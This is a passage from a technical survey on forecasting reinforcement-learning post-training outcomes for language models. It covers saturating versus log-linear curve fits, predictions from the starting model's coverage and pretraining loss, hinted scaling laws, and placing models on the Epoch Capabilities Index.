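The asymptote determines where the run ends up, and $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ determine how fast it gets there. The procedure for estimating them has four steps:

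1. Every 100 training steps, test the model on the 1,000 held-out prompts, with 16 answers to each.
2. Discard the results from the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, about one pass through the data. The score climbs almost in a straight line during this period and only later follows the curve.
3. Try 71 values of $A$ between 0.45 and 0.80 with 100 values of $C_{\text{mid}}$, find the best $B$ for each pair, and keep the combination with the smallest squared errors.
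4. Continue the run and compare the new scores with the extended curve.

Held-out prompts also give a much smoother curve than the training reward. Each training step in the standard setup uses a different set of 48 prompts. If the chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across problems, as in Miller's example, the average success rate in one step has a standard error of about 4.4 points. The held-out score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, because the prompts stay the same and only the 16,000 sampled answers vary.

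Researchers who forecast pretraining usually fit a power law, $R = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. The saturating curve approaches this formula at high compute, but the two give different forecasts when fitted to the earlier part of a run. On the largest run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both times, close to where the scores levelled off. The search in step 3 capped the asymptote at 0.80, but this limit did not produce the result, because 0.645 is well inside the search range.

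### How demanding the tests were

The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing methods they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores followed it closely. The curve also held for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that can take images, although the training problems were all text.

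These results are impressive, but much of the levelling off had happened before the forecasts began. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published parameters.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Tested up to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain made by end of fit | Share made by end of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
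| 8B model, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

In the longest run, the curve predicted a further rise of about 1.6 points if the model started at 0.30, and at most 3 points whatever the starting score. A forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate. The test does rule out steady growth, because if the score had kept rising as much per doubling of compute as it did between 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it would have ended almost 3 points above the curve. The study therefore shows that developers can use the curve to predict how a stable run will finish once its score has begun to flatten, but it provides little evidence about forecasts made from the first tenth of a run.

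The fit also varies slightly between repeats of the same run. Three ScaleRL runs with the same settings gave asymptotes within 0.015 of their centre, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

No curve of this form can predict a collapse. The DeepSeek-style GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers' first baseline after about 3,500. In both cases, a growing share of answers was hitting the length limit before finishing. At the standard batch size, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers were cut off, while in the stable 8B run the share stayed below 5% most of the time. Developers should therefore plot this share next to the score, since it can give a warning that the score doesn't.

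Leaving out unstable runs makes the curve look more dependable than it is. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to text-only runs, using on average the first 71% of the scores and checking the fit against the rest. When a run is too erratic for the curve, the paper uses the highest observed score as the ceiling. That is a sensible fallback, but the developer of a new run doesn't know in advance whether it will be too erratic.

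### What moved the asymptote and what only changed the speed

For a developer choosing between recipes, the asymptote matters more than early progress. These are some of the fitted values for ScaleRL:

| Run | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, batch of 768, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
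| Batch of 2,048 (the 100,000-hour run) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 32 answers per prompt, same total batch | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model all raised the asymptote, but the first two also slowed early progress a great deal. If the 14,000-token and 32,000-token runs both start at 0.30, the fitted curves put the shorter-answer run 7 points ahead at 16,000 GPU-hours, and the longer-answer run overtakes it only at about 35,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared raw scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would therefore choose the setting with the lower asymptote.

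The effect of the algorithm depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues first added each improvement to a basic recipe. Later they reversed one choice at a time in ScaleRL, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice | Effect when added to the basic recipe | Effect of reversing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | $A$ rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference on the 8B model |
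| CISPO loss instead of DAPO | Much higher $A$ | Similar $A$, slower progress |
| Ignoring prompts whose rollouts all score the same | Higher $A$ | Similar $A$ |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | Little difference | Similar $A$ |

The precision matters because developers generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This difference causes an error in the ratio ρ, which GRPO uses to limit its updates. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit on ρ. Both methods exclude a token from the update once it has moved past the limit, while CISPO keeps the token and caps its weight.

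None of the reversals in ScaleRL moved the asymptote by more than the 0.02 margin. Khatri and colleagues conclude that details such as normalization and the choice of prompts mainly affect efficiency, while the loss and the batch size can move the asymptote. They are less consistent about asynchronous training, in which some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the model. They list it among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix counts it among the few that move the asymptote. The two asynchronous methods they compared had similar measured asymptotes.

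The estimates from the basic recipe are also much less certain. That recipe was stable for only about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fit discards the first 1,500, which leaves roughly 13 evaluations to estimate three parameters. The 0.02 margin comes from longer and more stable runs, so it probably understates the uncertainty in a figure such as 0.52.

A higher asymptote on held-out training problems doesn't guarantee a better benchmark score. In runs with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising.

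### Why a straight line can fit just as well

The simplest alternative to the saturating curve is a log-linear form, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Early in a run, the two can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a run has $R_0$ = 0.30, $A$ = 0.61, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 3,000 GPU-hours, and a developer draws a log-linear line through the scores at 3,000 and 6,000 GPU-hours.

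| GPU-hours | Saturating curve | Log-linear line |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 6,000 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 12,000 | 0.548 | 0.558 |
| 24,000 | 0.576 | 0.610 |
| 100,000 | 0.601 | 0.716 |

At 12,000 GPU-hours, the line and the curve give forecasts only one point apart. The line reaches the curve's asymptote at 24,000 GPU-hours and is 11.5 points too high at 100,000.

Choosing the saturating form doesn't remove the problem. Near its midpoint, the curve is approximately

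$$R(C) \approx \frac{R_0 + A}{2} + \frac{B(A - R_0)}{4}\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}$$

Scores from this part of the run mostly determine the product $B(A - R_0)$, so a low ceiling approached quickly and a high ceiling approached slowly give nearly the same scores. For example, a curve with $A$ = 0.80, $B$ = 0.65 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,300 matches the first curve at 3,000 GPU-hours (0.455) and 6,000 (0.507), and is less than a point away from it at 1,500. But at 100,000 GPU-hours it gives 0.707, while the first curve gives 0.601. The developer can tell the two apart only by training until the curve bends.

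*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the log-linear form for most of its runs because they stopped before levelling off. Only the runs on its smallest model, with 20 million parameters, provided enough data to determine an asymptote. A log-linear forecast is reasonable for the next doubling of compute, but it has to fail eventually because no success rate can exceed 100%.

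### A test on other benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues compared the two forms on scores from separate benchmarks, which is closer to what most forecasters want. For each of their two text-only Qwen runs, one on mathematics alone and the other with programming added, they fitted both forms to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and saturating curves fitted about equally well. After that they diverged, and neither was consistently more accurate. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run levelled off, so the saturating curve was more accurate on MATH-500, AIME and the planning test ACPBench, while the log-linear curve overestimated scores by a growing margin. Forecasts were reliable for the mathematics benchmarks and for the average over all benchmarks, but less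 reliable for programming and planning. Averages are easier to predict partly because random fluctuations on individual benchmarks cancel out.

The fitted asymptotes are a good reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, once measuring compute in GPU-hours and once in training steps, and a real ceiling should not depend on this choice.

| Run and benchmark | Score at step 200 (%) | Asymptote from GPU-hours (%) | Asymptote from steps (%) |
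|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics run, MATH-500 | 87.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics run, AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics run, LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mixed run, MATH-500 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Mixed run, AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mixed run, LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Mixed run, ACPBench | 72.1 | 76.2 | 74.0 |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed run's asymptote is 48.5% by one measure and 38.0% by the other. The mathematics run's asymptote on the same benchmark is 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and its midpoint is beyond a million GPU-hours. These values only mean that the scores hadn't started to level off. One of the AIME 2024 asymptotes is slightly below the score the model had already reached.

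Cheng and colleagues also explain why both forms fit. Using their model of strategy choice, they prove that both approximate the scores over a limited stretch of training. The approximation is good over short stretches and worsens over longer ones. In one case they calculate, the probability of choosing a working strategy rises from 65% to 95%, and the error is guaranteed to be at most 4.9 points for the saturating curve and 1.75 for the line. The proof doesn't require the fitted asymptote to equal the score the run would finally reach, so a good fit is evidence about the next stretch of training but not about the model's ultimate limit.

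A developer can therefore fit both forms and treat the gap between their forecasts as a rough minimum for the uncertainty. In the worked example, this would give a forecast of 0.55 to 0.56 for 12,000 GPU-hours, which is narrow enough to be useful, and 0.60 to 0.72 for 100,000, which is mostly a reason to wait for more data.

### Forecasting from the first fifth of a run

Published scaling studies usually use carefully controlled runs, but in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on 682 public training runs of much more varied quality. The forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and predicted its value at eight later points. Some forecasters were language models, which also received the run's settings, a description and parts of its code.

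The researchers compare every forecast with the simplest one possible, that the last observed value will stay the same:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of repeating the last value}}$$

The error ratios are averaged geometrically over runs. A skill of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Forecaster | Pretraining loss | RL runs | Community runs of all kinds |
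|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Best curve fitter | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Pretraining loss falls smoothly, so a curve fitter forecasts it about as well as a leading language model does. On RL runs, the curve fitter barely beats repeating the last value. Skill is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the error of repeating the last value. If that error is 10 points, a forecast with a skill of 0.13 is off by 8.7 points and one with a skill of 0.43 is off by 5.7. Some language models did worse than repeating the last value, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a skill of −0.15.

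Part of Claude Opus 5's advantage came from information that isn't in the curve. Its skill on RL runs was 0.43 with the description and code and 0.33 without them. For example, a description can show that a flat start is only a warm-up period, which can't be determined by fitting a curve to the scores alone.

These results are compatible with those of Khatri and colleagues. The curve fitters in the main comparison included power laws and a network trained on artificial learning curves, but not the ScaleRL curve. The forecasts also started earlier, and many of the logs record noisy training rewards instead of scores on a large held-out test. Even the stable 100,000-hour ScaleRL run was far from flat after 20% of its compute, when the model had made about 74% of its total gain. Fitting the ScaleRL curve to the same public runs would show how much of the difference comes from the formula rather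 than the data.

Warnings of failure were weak too. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 failed runs, not all of them RL, with 200 healthy ones. When shown a run at 2% of its training budget before the failure, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a more realistic test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of failures. A rule based on how far the model had drifted from its starting point did better, but the researchers had used that measure to label 38 of the failures.

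Developers often want a forecast to decide which of several runs to continue. On pretraining runs, forecasts by GPT-5.6 Sol saved a third or more of the training budget compared with continuing the runs that were ahead, but on RL runs they did no better. Neither method is safe when the runs differ in a setting that slows early progress, because a slower run can later overtake the others, as happened with longer answers and larger batches.

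### Vision-language models and agents

Hardly anyone has published a curve fitted to part of an RL run on a vision-language model or an agent and then tested on the rest. The closest result for a large multimodal model comes from Meta, which reports that Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training data rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta calls the gains predictable but publishes neither a slope nor a forecast, so nobody outside the company can use the curve to predict another run. The training success rate must also level off eventually, and the published part of the curve doesn't show where.

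Training steps are a convenient measure of compute, but the compute used per step can change during a run. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, going from 200 steps to 350, a 75% increase, took nearly 100% more GPU-hours because the answers grew longer. Muse Spark's training included a penalty on thinking time, and on tests such as AIME the model's answers first grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew longer again. A line that is straight when plotted against steps could therefore bend when plotted against GPU-hours.

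Other papers on visual tasks report rising scores without fitting a curve to them. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) describes a model that learns when to use tools on images and videos. Its accuracy rose from about 0.60 to 0.70 during RL, while its answers quickly got shorter because it stopped calling tools it didn't need. The small game-playing agent trained by Zhang and colleagues improved steadily over 150 training steps, but they did not test whether early scores predicted later ones. Someone with the evaluation logs from either project could run that test without further training.

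Agent benchmarks are especially hard to fit because they are small and the gain can come early. *T1* (2026) reports RL on a text-only agent that works in a command-line terminal, evaluated every ten steps on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Checkpoint | Score (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 39 |
| After SFT, before RL | 49.4 | 44 |
| RL step 10 | 56.2 | 50 |
| RL steps 20–60 | 55.1–57.3 | 49–51 |

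Most of the improvement came before the first evaluation, and later changes in the score were no larger than the differences between repeated tests of one checkpoint. Many different curves would fit these scores, and choosing among them would require more evaluations in the first ten steps and many more tasks. The average number of tool calls per task rose from 10.4 to 20.7 during training, so the agent was still changing while its score stayed flat. Longer attempts can run out of time, so a different time limit might have produced a different curve from the same training.

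Some researchers have fitted curves across separate agent runs instead of along one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the size of the model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and fits

$$L = 0.85\,N^{-0.30} + 0.10$$

where $L$ is the loss and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model removes about 19% of the loss above the floor of 0.10. This helps a developer decide how large a model to train, but it can't say how the second half of a run will go, and nobody has checked it above 32 billion parameters.

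Some tasks may have no usable curve. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL in general, argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments, and that earlier studies mostly fitted curves without checking their predictions. In RL the model generates its own training data, so a model that discovers a new way to reach its goal can start learning from situations it had never encountered. The score may then jump after a long flat period, as it did in the film-quotation experiment, where a curve fitted to the flat part would have predicted no gain.

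Forecasting may also be harder for vision-language models because gains in reasoning and perception could level off at different times. If reasoning had nearly stopped improving after 5,000 GPU-hours while perception was still improving slowly, a single curve fitted at that point would put the asymptote too low. Evaluators could check for this by scoring every checkpoint with and without images, or on text and image versions of the same problems as in SeePhys Pro, and fitting a separate curve to each score. They would need several hundred held-out problems and a few repeated runs, and they would have to leave the last half of the compute out of the fit to test the forecast.

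## Predicting the gain from the starting model

Before an RL run begins, it has no scores to extrapolate from, so a forecast must rely on the starting checkpoint and on earlier runs with other models. In text-only experiments, this information predicts the final score fairly well. The gain is harder to predict, because a large difference between two models' final scores can simply reflect a large difference in their starting scores.

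### What the starting model can already do

When only a correct final answer earns a reward, RL can reinforce correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them. This is the coverage argument. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success is $1 - (1 - p)^{16}$:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
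|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups therefore contain no success and teach the model nothing.

The starting model's pass@16, which is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the training problems, is more informative than its accuracy. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 1%. One solves every problem 1% of the time, and the other solves a tenth of the problems 10% of the time and the rest never. Their pass@16 scores are 15% and 8%, and the second model gets no direct training signal from nine tenths of the problems.

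Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put the argument in mathematical form. They compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a reference distribution $\pi$ that contains good answers, and measure how often the model makes such an answer at least $N$ times rarer than the reference does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer drawn from the reference. A lower value is better. If an answer has a probability of 10% under the reference and 0.01% under the model, the ratio is 1,000. The model has only about a 1% chance of producing that answer in 100 attempts, so it counts as uncovered at $N$ = 100.

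Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes $N$ attempts and a scorer picks the best. For RL methods such as GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". There are also ways around the requirement. Partial credit, for example, let a vision-language model learn mazes it had never solved.

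They also warn against using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, as a substitute for coverage, because small errors add up over a long answer. An excess loss of 0.01 per token totals 5 over 500 tokens, and the simplest guarantee based on loss would then require about $e^{50}$ attempts to come within 10 points of the best possible success rate. The real number is usually far smaller. In one of their experiments, on a graph problem, the model's predictions kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse.

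Measuring pass@k directly avoids this problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes RL runs started from checkpoints saved early in pretraining. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so the paper suggests pass@k as a low-compute test of whether RL will help.

That result concerns the final score, which can be easy to predict even when RL adds nothing. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) put checkpoints prepared by AI agents through the same RL stage, with a limit of five hours. The final scores largely reflected the submitted checkpoints. Training reward rose mainly for checkpoints that started low, such as the original model (from 0.002 to 0.131). It stayed flat or fell for those that already answered in the expected format, including the best three. Anyone using pass@k to predict gains should therefore plot it against the change in score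 as well as the final score.

### From pretraining loss to final score in chess

The most complete attempt to link pretraining to RL uses chess, because it let the researchers repeat the whole process many times. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes language models pretrained on up to 52 billion tokens of human games, written as moves. The models then went through SFT on lists of possible continuations, and then GRPO on chess puzzles. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

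The researchers ran RL from 36 checkpoints of four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. They fitted the results with a law that is log-linear in RL compute, instead of the saturating curve:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{10^{20}}$$

$R$ is accuracy on puzzles of medium difficulty, $L$ is the pretraining loss on unseen games, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is RL compute in arithmetic operations. At $10^{20}$ operations the second term is zero, so $f(L)$ is the score at that point. The slope $g$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted functions are

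$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}, \qquad g(N,T) = a + b\log_{10}T + c\log_{10}N$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. For a model with a pretraining loss of 0.55, the formula gives a score of 14% after $10^{20}$ operations of RL. With a loss of 0.50 it gives 24%. A separate fit puts the scores before RL at about 6% and 10%, so the better-pretrained model also gains more, at 14 points compared with 8.

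More pretraining data also made the slope steeper. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4. For the 20-million-parameter models, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss.

The researchers tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others:

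| Test | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| One run left out, pretraining loss measured | 1.0 |
| One run left out, pretraining loss predicted from size and tokens | 1.9 |
| All 20M, 50M or 200M runs left out | 1.3–1.7 |
| All 680M runs left out | 4.8 |

The last row is the best guide when forecasting for a model larger than any in the fit. An error of 4.8 points is about a third of the 14-point gain in the example, so a forecast can be useful for the final score but poor for the gain.

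The law also predicts the level of a run better than its slope, as the researchers acknowledge. Predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.97 for the level and 0.89 for the slope. The slope correlation fell to 0.79 when the researchers left out a whole model size. With predicted pretraining loss, the forecasts for at least half of the runs fitted worse than a flat line at the run's own average. The researchers point out that this is a harsh test because some runs were nearly flat, but the result confirms that much of the law's success comes from telling strong models from weak ones.

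They suggest that optimizer details or differences in the training data may explain the unpredictable part of the slope. A flaw in the SFT stage, where the intended method for handling longer inputs was not active, may also have affected the slope. Correcting this helped small models most, so the fit may slightly overestimate the advantage of larger models.

The chess experiments differed from ordinary language tasks in that the models used a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, each puzzle had a single accepted solution, and no model had more than about a billion parameters. But the researchers found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter text model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster. All of them came from one pretraining run, so the experiment did not test the effect of model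 size or other data mixtures.

These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' warning about pretraining loss. The chess models all learned from the same kind of data with the same recipe, and then a lower loss usually means a better model. Comparing the losses of models from different developers would be much riskier. Outsiders also rarely know a commercial model's pretraining loss, although OpenAI published a record of its own in November 2026.

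### Model size and repeated data

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied much larger models but didn't vary the pretraining. They trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 similar ones. All of the problems were text. They describe the failure rate $L$, the share of test problems a model gets wrong, with a power law:

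$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$E(N)$ sets the height of each model's curve and $k(N)$ sets how quickly the failure rate falls. For the base models, which had no earlier chat training, $K_{\max}$ is 0.135 and $N_0$ is 13.1 billion parameters. The middle columns below are calculated from these values.

| Model size (billion parameters) | $k$ | Reduction in failures from ten times the compute (%) | Accuracy after RL (%) |
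|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 0.047 | 10 | 33.8 |
| 32 | 0.096 | 20 | 54.0 |
| 72 | 0.114 | 23 | 60.7 |

A 7-billion-parameter model that fails on 70% of problems would fail on about 63% after ten times as much RL. Larger models learn faster, but each increase in size helps less, and even an infinitely large model would remove only about 27% of its failures with each tenfold increase in RL. At low compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

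To test the law, Tan and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the learning speed of the largest. The fitted values give a slope of $k$ = 0.122 for the 72-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.114 in the table. But the paper gives no formula for $E(N)$, so a forecaster would still need at least one score from the new model to set the height of its curve. The reported R² > 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation is between small models that almost always fail and large ones that fail less than half the time.

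The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with different constants, so a developer can't simply apply the Qwen constants to another family. Ten times the compute removes about 21% of failures for the chat-trained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The order of the training problems, from easy to hard, may also have affected the slopes. Because a power law has no floor above zero, it can't be used to predict where a run will level off. The researchers offer an S-shaped alternative with a minimum failure rate in an appendix, but leave some of its terms undetermined.

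Tan and colleagues tested the effect of repeating data by replacing the full dataset with smaller subsets, repeated to keep the total amount of training fixed. With 7-billion-parameter models, test accuracy was about the same when every problem appeared up to 25 times, but the models clearly overfitted at 100 repetitions. A developer with a few thousand good problems may therefore not need many more to raise accuracy. The experiment didn't measure coverage, which fell when Yue and colleagues repeated their data about as often.

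The forecasts also apply only to mathematics. Training improved results on other mathematics benchmarks but barely changed results on programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Giving hints to models that score zero

All of these methods need scores above zero from the smaller models. On a hard benchmark, several small models may all score 0%, which leaves a forecaster with no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, solve this by making the benchmark easier in controlled steps:

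- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token.

For truncation and masking, they remove the final answer from the solution so the model can't copy it. They then fit one S-shaped curve to the scores of all the small models at every hint level, and use it to predict a larger model's score with no hint.

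This works because showing a model more of the solution has roughly the same effect as using a larger model. For example, suppose a model trained with $10^{20}$ operations needs to see 40% of the solution to reach 30% accuracy, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces that share by 10 percentage points. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations should then reach 30% accuracy without seeing any of the solution.

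In one test, the researchers used models pretrained with up to $10^{20}$ operations to predict the score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The true score was 25.9%. The prediction from logit mixing was within 3 points, while the prediction from an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five combinations of benchmark and model family, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Ordinary curve fitting did worst on Qwen2.5, where it used two small models to forecast a score of almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

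The comparison somewhat favours hints because it excludes cases in which every model already scored above zero, where the ordinary method should do better. Logit mixing also needs a strong model that splits text into the same tokens. Its average error was 3.3 points with repeated training runs, but 10.2 points with only one run at most sizes.

These are forecasts across model sizes, so they don't directly predict how much RL will improve one model. To test whether hinted scores predict that gain, a developer could measure them on several starting checkpoints and then train each checkpoint with the same RL recipe. Hints also help developers choose between weak checkpoints. On AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked seven very similar models about as well as five ordinary attempts did.

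### Predictors that learn from earlier runs

A neural network can also learn what training curves usually look like. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 144 pretraining runs. It predicts the rest of a new run's benchmark scores from the first 20% of them and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens.

On 66 text classification tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the standard method used the true future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end up performing better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the standard method. Its uncertainty estimates were also good, since ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

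About 90% of the improvement came from learning the shapes of past score curves, and the token probabilities added the rest. The network still needs the first fifth of a run, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start one. Its training examples were all pretraining runs, whose curves are much smoother than RL curves. Zhao and colleagues also trained their own forecaster, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on public logs and descriptions of training runs. It matched the best commercial model on loss curves but not on RL rewards.

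### What has been tried on images and agents

None of the fitted laws or learned predictors in this section has a published test on RL with images. The chess models read moves as text, and van Adrichem and colleagues removed every question with an image from the benchmark of expert questions they used. For vision-language models, the closest attempts use pass@k to choose between SFT and RL on medical images, or use perceptual headroom to predict gains, and the evidence for both is weak. Hints would need some changes for visual tasks, because a written solution to a geometry problem often states the lengths in the diagram and so would help the model with perception as well as reasoning. Testing hints that only describe the image separately from hints that only explain the method would show which kind of help the model needs.

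Researchers have begun to use hints with agents. A pretrained model usually fails at agent tasks because it has never learned to call tools, even if it knows a lot about programming. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes giving such a model the first few steps of another agent's work, which might show the structure of a software project without revealing the solution. Every model gets the same opening steps and must do the rest itself.

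*Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes a method that gives the model much more help. It starts the model just before the decisive step of a leading model's successful attempt, then checks whether any of $K$ continuations completes the task. This is meant to predict how well the model will work as a coding agent after further training. Starting so late probably makes the test better at separating weak models, but it leaves out much of what makes agent tasks hard, such as finding the relevant files and recovering from early mistakes. Comparing predictions from several starting points would show how much help a model can get before the test stops measuring those skills.

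## Placing successive releases on a common scale

A single benchmark can measure the gain from one training run, but it can't track progress over many generations of models. Early models fail almost every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly, so the score only separates the models in between. Two widely used scales avoid this problem. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both scales show fast and fairly steady progress, but neither measures visual ability separately.

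### How quickly a benchmark stops being useful

Leading models used up most of the room for improvement on OSWorld in about two years and on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. Switching to a harder benchmark breaks the trend, because evaluators rarely run old models on new tests. A benchmark also can't distinguish between models when it is much too hard or too easy for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They also note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

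The ECI grew out of this work. It treats a benchmark score as the result of a contest between the model and the test:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point.

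Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, has one of 0.21. The last row below is calculated from the formula.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (%) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 | 25 |
| 145 | 49 | 48 |
| 150 | 59 | 72 |
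| 174 | 91 | over 99 |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the highest ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a benchmark like ARC-AGI separates the leading models for about a year, and one like WeirdML does so for about two and a half years.

The slope also affects how gains from RL convert to ECI points. If training raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, the gain corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 2 on ARC-AGI. The conversion assumes that the model has improved generally. If the training tasks resembled the benchmark, the model's score on it may have risen by 10 percentage points while its scores on other benchmarks stayed the same.

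### Linking two models that share no test

Suppose an older model took only Test 1 and a newer model took only Test 2, while a third model, released between them, took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the older model's ECI is 120. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| Model | Test 1 (%) | Test 2 (%) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 | (4) | 120.0 |
| Middle | 70 | 20 | 136.9 |
| Newer | (93) | 60 | 154.9 |

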